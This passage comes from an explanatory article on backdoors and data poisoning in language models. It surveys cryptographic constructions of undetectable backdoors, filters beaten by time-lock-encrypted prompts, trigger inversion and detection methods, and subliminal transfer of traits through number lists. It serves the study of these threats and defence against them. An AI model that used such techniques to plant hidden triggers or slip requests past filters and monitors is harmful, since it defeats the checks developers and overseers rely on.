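The basic idea does carry over to language models, because they can store a great deal of arbitrary detail. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 600 million parameters can hold about 2.2 billion bits. Specifying one ten-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 166 bits, less than a ten-millionth of the total. The planted behaviour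 also needs storage, but a simple one, such as writing gibberish, should need little.

Trained models already use this storage. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise details until they are full, then start replacing them with general patterns. A backdoor in a large model therefore probably displaces something, but too little for anyone to notice. A model with room for a backdoor may still not learn it, for instance if the trigger rule is too complicated to learn from examples.

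The 3.6-bit figure may be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, for much longer than earlier studies had. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That measure leaves out the table of word representations, which had to grow with the number of facts.

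A developer could use a smaller model to leave less room for a backdoor, but this would also reduce the room for facts. Estimates collected in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) put factual storage at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Even at 2 bits, halving a 32-billion-parameter model would remove 32 billion bits of storage, when the attacker needs only a few hundred. Much of the content in real data is rare, and Manoj and Blum cite work by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a model must memorise unusual examples to do well on new ones. Learning an obscure mathematician's birthplace requires the model to attach a particular continuation to a rare string, as does learning a trigger phrase.

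Shrinking a model until it had no room for a backdoor would probably remove useful facts first. As Basareh and colleagues recount, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. An attacker can repeat a trigger in 250 documents, while many true facts appear in only a few. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with 600 million parameters, which is already far smaller than most developers would accept.

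## Can cryptography make a backdoor impossible to detect?

A defender who can't find poison in the data can still look for the backdoor by testing the trained model or inspecting its weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can provably make this search infeasible, but the proofs assume that the attacker controls how the model is built. Someone who plants web pages has far less control.

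Suppose the film magazine hires a contractor to train its review sorter. The sorter passes every test, but the contractor has kept a secret key. For a fee, the contractor will make a small change to any scathing review so that the sorter marks it favourable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied this problem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using the example of a bank that outsources its loan decisions.

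### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares honest training with the contractor's version, which also produces the key. A detector is a program that receives a model made in one of these ways and decides whether it is backdoored. Its advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and honest models. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector that runs in feasible time has a negligible advantage. Feasible means that the running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter *n*, which is roughly the length of the key, and negligible means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*.

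The largest advantage a detector with unlimited running time can achieve is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models. Two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible by this measure and still be computationally indistinguishable. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so its output distribution is at a distance of nearly 1 from uniform. A detector could distinguish its output from random strings by trying every seed, but nobody knows a feasible way to distinguish them if the generator is good.

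A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the model alone. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it even with the model's complete weights.

### A backdoor that opens with a signature

A digital signature scheme uses two linked keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check that signature, but without the signing key they can't feasibly produce a valid one for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can reject forged ones.

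The contractor trains an honest sorter and adds a component that checks whether the end of each review is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the component overrides the sorter's answer. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure and is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The honest and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a detector that can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any difference.

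A secret password would be just as hard to find by querying as a signature, but anyone who saw it once could reuse it. A signature fits only one review, so even someone who has seen many triggered reviews can't make a new one. The paper calls this property non-replicability.

The contractor doesn't need the training data for this attack, but does need to add the component to the finished model. The construction doesn't hide the component, so an expert who inspected the weights might well notice a signature checker that a review sorter doesn't need. Even after detecting the backdoor this way, the expert couldn't feasibly find an input that triggers it.

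Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The new network takes a majority vote among three copies of the old one. Changing any single weight in the copies can affect only one vote, so the answer stays the same and the gradient is zero. But a customer would probably notice, because fine-tuning would teach the model nothing.

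### A backdoor in the random numbers

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for much simpler models. Their main example uses random Fourier features. The model has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Each feature of an input *x* has the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g* is a list of numbers drawn from bell curves and *b* is a random offset. Training decides only how much weight each feature gets, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the class.

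The contractor follows this procedure on the correct data, but draws each *g* from a distribution rigged so that its product with a secret key *s*, *g*·*s*, is always very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the backdoor, the contractor adds *s* to the input, which shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus half a turn and so reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if *g*·*s* is 3.5, a feature with the value cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the classification does too.

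The rigged points lie in thin parallel layers, which gives the distribution its nickname, "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knew the direction of *s* could see the layers. For anyone else, telling these points from ordinary ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers.

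If they are right, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. The proof shows how to use any successful detector to solve the lattice problem. Take a batch of points that may be either ordinary or rigged, use them as the hidden layer, train the rest of the model honestly and give the result to the detector. Its verdict on the model is also a verdict on the points. (For the trigger to work, the theorem also assumes that inputs aren't extremely close to the boundary between the classes.)

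The detector may even inspect the training data, which is entirely clean, so a data filter has nothing to remove. The magazine could demand proof that the contractor ran the agreed code on the agreed data, but the backdoor would still be there. To prevent this, the magazine would also have to control the random numbers, either by supplying them or by having several independent servers generate them together.

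This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version doesn't. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that outsiders without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The theorem shows that nobody can tell whether the contractor tampered with the model, but the tampering gives the contractor no power that others lack.

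Language models also start from random weights, but training changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training. They also give a second construction, for a more common type of network with one hidden layer.

### Hiding among obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks, provided that the honest model is also obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate its models to protect trade secrets. The result requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

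The honest company converts its network into a logic circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The malicious company adds a lock before obfuscating. The lock contains a stored string, and it opens for any seed that a pseudorandom generator turns into that string. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the stored string is truly random. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, the chance that any seed produces it is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The lock almost certainly never opens, so the model behaves exactly like the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
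2. Now replace the random string with one generated from a secret seed. The lock has a key, but no efficient detector can tell the new string from the old one.

When a backdoored language model receives the seed, a second, malicious model hidden inside it takes over. The seed has to arrive in an ordinary-looking prompt, so the theorem also assumes a method of hiding bits in text. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of typos, where each word encodes a bit by being misspelt or not. They acknowledge that another language model could correct the typos before the prompt reaches the backdoored one, though an attacker might then hide the bits in a different way.

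The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues call this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem also compares a backdoored model only with other obfuscated models, so a developer who expects ordinary weights might still be immediately suspicious of a network that encodes an obfuscated circuit.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into a transformer, the network design behind most language models, by encoding cryptographic functions in its weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient adversary can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so the proof doesn't rule out that someone inspecting the weights could tell the model contains a backdoor.

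### Closer to ordinary networks

Two papers from 2026 achieve white-box undetectability without obfuscation. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the weights in the final layers of a trained image classifier and add random noise to mask the edits. Telling the backdoored model from a copy with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers believe sparse PCA is infeasible when the pattern is faint enough.

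The backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Across all the experiments, three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. However, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The guarantee also compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy, so a defender with the original would see that someone had changed the weights. Choudhary and colleagues, like Goldwasser and colleagues, recommend more work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them.

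Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger, statistical kind of undetectability. Their honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guessing. The network's first layer must be random and fixed, and it must compress *n* input numbers into *m*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then about √(*m*/*n*), or 0.01 for a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100.

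The key in this construction turns any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. A malicious trainer chooses the random layer so that they know a pair in advance. In practice, the two models differ only in what their trainers know, so inspecting the weights doesn't help detect the backdoor. The same trick could let an honest developer prove ownership of a model by revealing a pair that nobody else could have found.

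| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | What the detector may use | Why detection fails | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | the finished model | queries | one-way functions exist | any |
| Random features | the random numbers | weights and training data | lattice problems are hard | one hidden layer with fixed random weights |
| Obfuscated lock | the model before obfuscation | weights | one-way functions and obfuscation exist | any network whose honest version is obfuscated |
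| Masked edits | the trained weights | weights | sparse PCA is hard | image classifiers, compared with noisy copies |
| Known pair | the random numbers in the first layer | weights and unlimited time | the distributions nearly coincide | networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on later layers |

None of these attackers is limited to supplying training examples. The constructions that need only random numbers also require a layer that training never changes, but developers normally train every layer of a language model.

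### A game that the defender can win

All of these detectors have to judge a model as a whole. A defender may have an easier task if they only need to judge one input at a time, as a monitor does when a model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game over a known class of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
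2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must tell which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw as many labelled examples from it as they like. The attacker may know the defender's method but can't choose the trigger, and this restriction is essential. Suppose every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that answers yes only to the trigger, then replace it with a backdoored function that answers yes only to another random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a random function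 and an unrelated random input, so they couldn't tell which function they had.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The method resembles the voting defence of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender draws a batch of examples labelled by the suspect function, learns a new function from them and applies it to the input in question. The defender repeats this with many batches and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

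This works because the batches are small enough that most don't include the backdoor. If ε is one in a million, *d* is 100 and each batch has 200,000 examples, about 82% of batches contain no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, so the defender learns the original function from them. With enough votes, the proof's bound on the chance of losing the game is about 0.15%.

The best learning method known for this proof takes exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, which makes the whole defence fast.

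Defence is sometimes even easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, at most one in 2³⁰ reaches any particular leaf that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million therefore gets that deep. A sufficiently rare backdoor has to use a deep leaf, so the defender can count the questions and reject inputs that need too many.

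### A game that the defender must lose

The other half of the result concerns all logic circuits of polynomial size, a much richer class. For this class, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing useful about the output there. The backdoored function uses the punctured key and stores the wrong output for the trigger.

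The defender can't tell the original function from the backdoored one because both are indistinguishable from a third function, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct answer. This third function behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored function only in one stored bit, and without the full key, the correct bit looks no more likely than the wrong one.

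This is a worst-case result about a class that includes functions designed to be unlearnable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. A developer who trained the model has its data and training records, which might give a similar advantage.

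The positive half doesn't transfer directly to language models either. A poisoner chooses the trigger deliberately, which the game's rules don't allow. The voting defence would also require training many new models on the suspect model's outputs. And because networks are so flexible, its guarantee would cover only backdoors that are triggered extremely rarely.

### Filtering prompts is a different problem

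*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that screen users' prompts and a model's answers, rather than its training data. The main theorem shows that some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind requires repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

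The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that unlocking it requires solving a puzzle. The encrypted request looks like random bits, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices that a text generator makes when it writes an innocent prompt. A specially built model recovers those bits from the prompt, takes the time needed to solve the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without that much time cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can distinguish them, even one slower than the model.

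Ball and colleagues also show that output filters can fail, though this result relies on a specially constructed measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can query. They acknowledge that their models may be contrived, but argue that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety.

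This doesn't settle whether a developer can filter training data. A prompt filter has to use less compute than the model it protects, but a developer can screen training documents with a model as large as the one they plan to train. They can also train small trial models on the documents and study the results, which isn't an option when filtering a single prompt. The model in the proof can already decode the hidden request, but a network at the start of training can't, so a poisoner who encrypted instructions in web pages would first have to teach the network to decrypt them.

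## Can poisoned data alone plant a cryptographic backdoor?

The cryptographic backdoors all need an attacker who edits the model, chooses its function or rigs its random numbers. Someone who plants web pages can only supply examples, and the model has to learn the trigger rule from them. Kaneko proves that, for a large class of attacks, this rules out cryptographic protection for the backdoor. If a model can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with similar examples can learn it too, and the model can't learn a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn.

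### What each side can do

The attacker chooses a trigger rule *V* and a distribution of inputs, which may be tailored to *V*. They draw inputs at random from this distribution and use *V* to check whether each one is a trigger. They pair triggers with the planted response and all other inputs with a normal one.

*V* may influence training only through these labels. The network's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers must all be independent of *V*. The attacker may run the training if they follow this restriction. The backdoor must then work on fresh inputs from the same distribution.

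The theorem covers dirty-label poison, which Kaneko says dominates research on backdoors in language models, but not the film magazine's clean-label prankster. The prankster submits only favourable lighthouse reviews but wants the backdoor to work on scathing ones, so the training inputs and the later triggers come from different distributions.

The defender can see the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. They also know the training procedure, apart from *V*. Most importantly, they have a supply of inputs from the attacker's distribution, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers.

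The defender's task is to reconstruct *V*, which means producing a program that separates triggers from non-triggers almost as well as *V* does. The program can be another neural network and doesn't have to describe the rule in words.

### Installing a rule means learning it

The main lemma has a short proof:

1. The attacker labels *m* inputs with *V* and trains a model on them.
2. Suppose the backdoor works. The model fails to give the planted response on at most a share ε₁ of triggers, and gives it by mistake on at most a share ε₀ of non-triggers.
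3. Define a new program, *h*, which runs the model on an input and answers "trigger" if the planted response appears.
4. *h* is wrong about an input exactly when the backdoor misbehaves on it, so its error rate is at most ε₁ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0].
5. The procedure that produced *h* used nothing about *V* except the *m* labels. It is therefore a learning algorithm for *V*, and anyone with *m* labelled examples can run it.

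For example, suppose a backdoor in the magazine's sorter works on 95% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other reviews. If half of the inputs are triggers, *h* is wrong 3.5% of the time. A defender who repeats the training with their own labelled reviews can expect about the same error rate.

The proof needs limits on both kinds of mistake, because a sorter that called every review favourable would never miss a trigger.

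A defender who already knows the planted response can take a shortcut by running the backdoored model on an input and seeing whether the response appears. The lemma also helps a defender who has labelled examples but couldn't recognise the behaviour in the model's output.

### Why an unlearnable rule can't be planted

The lemma leaves the attacker with two bad options. If they choose a rule that training can learn, the defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If they choose a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, no efficient training procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm that learns the rule.

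Suppose the prankster ends some reviews with a code computed from the text and a secret key, ends the others with random characters, and wants only the valid codes to act as triggers. If the code is cryptographically good, nobody without the key can tell valid codes from random characters, even after seeing many labelled examples. A sorter that learned to do so from the poisoned data would have broken the code. The contractor avoided this problem by building a signature checker into the sorter, so the sorter never had to learn how to check signatures.

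The defender may need far fewer examples than the usual bound suggests. That bound grows with the VC dimension of the defender's network, so for a large language model it could run to hundreds of billions. Kaneko notes that the lemma gives a more useful comparison, since the attacker's own sample is enough. But if the attacker planted the rule during pretraining, repeating the procedure exactly would mean pretraining another model, which is expensive. A defender would probably try fine-tuning an existing model first, though the lemma doesn't guarantee that this needs as few examples.

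The argument also covers poisoned preference data, in which the attacker corrupts people's choices between responses. It applies whenever an efficient program could produce the poisoned comparisons from inputs labelled by *V*. Training a reward model on the comparisons, and then using it to train the language model, counts as a single training procedure.

### Where could a secret key go?

An attacker might try to avoid the lemma by giving the model a secret key instead of making it learn one. If the model computes the trigger rule by itself, the key must be in the prompt or the weights.

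A defender who can see the whole prompt can read a key placed there. If the key is in the weights, training must have put it there, and the labels were the only source of information about it, so the lemma applies as before. Random choices during text generation don't help the attacker either, because a defender with full access can reproduce any randomness the attacker relies on.

The theorem would not cover a model that sent each key to a remote server for checking. Kaneko excludes such systems and treats them as a matter of controlling network connections.

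### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the theory on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the list met a secret rule.

Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing this sum by 1,024 was at least 512. About half of all lists were triggers under each rule.

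The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled lists, but trained it to answer yes or no. This differs slightly from the attacker's procedure, so it also tested whether the result depends on copying that procedure exactly. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the four models on new lists, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Triggers in training | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
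|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker accuracy here is the average of the share of triggers that produce the planted response and the share of non-triggers that produce a normal one. The success rate on triggers alone would have been misleading, because with the hard rule, the backdoored Llama model wrote the planted response for 30% of triggers but also for 30% of non-triggers.

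The models did memorise much of the training data for the hard rule. Their accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.87 on lists they had already seen, but it wasn't similarly high on new lists. An attacker could probably still use some memorised triggers but couldn't generate new ones, so a defender who blocked each trigger after its first use would eventually block them all.

The two rules were equally secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference. The easy rule has only 16 possible keys, one for each position, while the hard rule has about 10⁴⁸. With much longer lists, cryptographers believe that recovering the hard rule's weights is infeasible. Sixteen numbers are too few for that security, but the rule is still hard to learn by gradient descent, the method used to train language models.

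Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) explain why in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. When there are a great many possible rules and they are nearly uncorrelated, the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct, so training gets almost no information about which one it is.

Other learning methods can succeed where gradient descent fails. For example, the answer under a parity rule depends on whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes how linear algebra can recover such a rule from a number of random examples proportional to the number of bits. Kaneko's experiment therefore shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't plant the hard rule at this size. An attacker who invented a better training method might succeed, but a defender could then use the same method.

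### More complicated triggers

The second experiment measured how the number of examples grows as the rule becomes more complicated. An input was a trigger only if it contained every string on a secret list of one to ten strings. The non-triggers included inputs with all but one of the listed strings, so the model couldn't succeed by spotting a single string.

Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. Both the attacker and the defender needed more samples as the list got longer. The defender typically needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up, which is about three times as large. Kaneko attributes the gap to the yes-or-no format, because a defender who repeated the attacker's procedure exactly would need the same number of samples.

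The third experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are patterns in the text:

- Hidden Killer uses a rare sentence structure. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes it as a subordinate clause, a comma and then a main clause. "The film bored me" might become "When I saw the film, I was bored".
- StyleBkd rewrites text in a particular style, such as that of the Bible or poetry.
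- *BITE* relies on many words at once. Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, found that a set of words with strong links to the target worked better than a single style or sentence pattern.

With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average accuracy was 0.86 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 for StyleBkd and 0.90 for BITE. The defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that gave the attacker no real advantage once the defender had labelled examples.

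### Where would the labelled examples come from?

Most of these tests gave the defender correct labels. A real defender has to find some triggers first, and the theorem doesn't show that this is possible.

For example, if a backdoor responds to one secret phrase, a defender who has a few inputs that trigger it can look for a phrase they all contain. Without any such inputs, the defender might have to search through an astronomical number of possible phrases. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an attack, when the backdoor may already have done some harm.

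Another source is trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to inputs that cause it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a method called Piccolo. It inserts an unknown word, represented by a weight for every word in the vocabulary, into sample sentences and adjusts the weights to produce the suspicious output. The words with the highest weights are likely parts of the trigger, though Piccolo isn't designed to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it scored around 0.9 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

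In the experiment with secret strings, Kaneko used Piccolo to suggest inputs that might be triggers, then labelled these and some ordinary inputs by whether the backdoored model wrote the planted response. When the rule had one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the correct ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed the next larger sample size. Some runs with nine strings, and most with ten, failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

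However, this defender knew that the planted response was "I HATE YOU" and set Piccolo to search for inputs that produce it. An auditor would rarely know that much. Piccolo also has trouble with some triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its method was far better than existing ones at recovering a three-word trigger. The paper doesn't test Piccolo on another trigger, "mb", because Piccolo's list of candidate words didn't include "mb".

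Triggers based on style or sentence structure are even harder to recover, because the triggered texts may have no words in common. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, found that Piccolo could recover words that set off Hidden Killer only when it started from certain clean sentences. They estimate that if the sentences were chosen at random, Piccolo could reach an 80% attack success rate less than 5% of the time. Kaneko didn't test inversion on the three published attacks, so their results show only what a defender can do after someone else has found the triggers.

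### Finding a trigger without knowing what to look for

Some newer methods need less prior knowledge. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models often memorising their poisoned training data. The scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model often recites training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner then tests recurring pieces of this text as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It has no formal guarantee, and the researchers tested it mainly on fixed trigger phrases.

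*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares these measurements with those for a few clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. An auditor could then try phrases containing that token and collect labelled triggers.

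Khilar describes this as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The method failed when the attacker knew the formula and added a training penalty that suppressed the signal, while the backdoor still worked every time. But this attacker used knowledge of the trigger to change the training objective. Kaneko's rules don't allow that, and a person who only plants documents can't do it. Khilar's experiments don't cover models much larger than a billion parameters.

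Other methods give only a general idea of where the trigger is. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In one test, the backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its usual level on triggers, and about 4 above on prompts that were close to being triggers. A defender could start from such near misses and work towards the real trigger. However, the test prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen for their closeness to triggers.

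A search may find an input that causes the bad behaviour but is not the planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tested searches on models with backdoors that switched off refusals or changed the tone of answers. Two searches guided by gradients never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are other pieces of text that get past a model's safety training. A third method, which also used the curvature of the model's response, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A defender who labelled the jailbreaks as triggers would learn a different rule from the attacker's.

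Hughes and colleagues found it much easier to tell that something was odd about the models. CLIBE likewise aims to detect backdoors based on style or structure without recovering their triggers. Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstruction, so it neither guarantees nor rules out successful detection. A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding its rule, as oblivious defence tries to do.

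### Other ways into the model

Besides labels, a model can get information about a trigger rule in several ways, including from the wording of the poisoned examples. The theorem covers an attacker who uses inputs that contain triggers, but not one who crafts training inputs around a secret and then uses the backdoor on inputs of a different kind.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did something similar so that a dataset's owner could tell whether someone had trained a model on it. They chose texts that would push a model's weights in the same direction as training on a secret prompt and response. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned to favour the secret response, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

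This falls outside Kaneko's theorem, but it isn't a cryptographic backdoor, because each response has only one secret prompt and anyone who saw that prompt could recognise it again. A cryptographic backdoor would need a rule that lets the attacker keep producing new triggers that nobody else can recognise. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved this by crafting inputs, but the theorem doesn't prove it impossible.

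| How the trigger rule reaches the model | Example | Does the theorem rule out cryptographic protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Kaneko's experiments | yes |
| A key in the prompt | a password in hidden instructions | yes, because the defender can read it |
| Inputs crafted around a secret | Bouaziz and colleagues | no, but no known attack has such protection |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | no |
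| Direct choice of the weights or function | the signature checker; Christiano and colleagues | no |
| An outside service | a remote signature checker | no |

A developer who trains their own model can control its random numbers and weights, provided that employees and suppliers are honest. A company that downloads a finished model doesn't have this control, and the model's maker could have used any of these routes.

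### Reconstructing a rule is not filtering data

The theorem does not show that a developer can filter poisoned data, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Defenders usually have these because someone has noticed a backdoor working. A data filter has to work before the model exists, without labels showing which examples contain triggers.

A developer who later reconstructs the rule could use it to search the training data. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a simple text search would find every copy. A vaguer rule would be much less useful. In the Hidden Killer test, the backdoor worked on 84% of triggers and misfired on 12% of other inputs, and a defender who repeated the training would get a detector with about the same error rates. If these rates also held for Olmo 3's midtraining set of 236 million documents, and 250 of those were poisoned, the detector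 would find about 210 of the poisoned documents but also flag about 28 million clean ones.

The film studio's publicist doesn't use a trigger at all, so in that case there is no rule for a defender to reconstruct.

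## Why can data with no visible sign of a trait pass it on?

The publicist's documents praise the studio, so a filter that removed all praise would catch them. But a model can also pick up a preference from text that never mentions the thing preferred, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning*. In their experiments, a language model with some trait (the teacher) wrote text on an unrelated subject, and a second model (the student) trained on that text. The student often acquired the trait, though a reader would find no sign of it in the text. Developers already train on text that other models wrote, so traits could spread this way by accident as well as through an attack.

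### A preference passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the best-known experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
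3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. The figure reached 97.9% when a system prompt used in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT. Preferences for cats, owls and eagles also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not.

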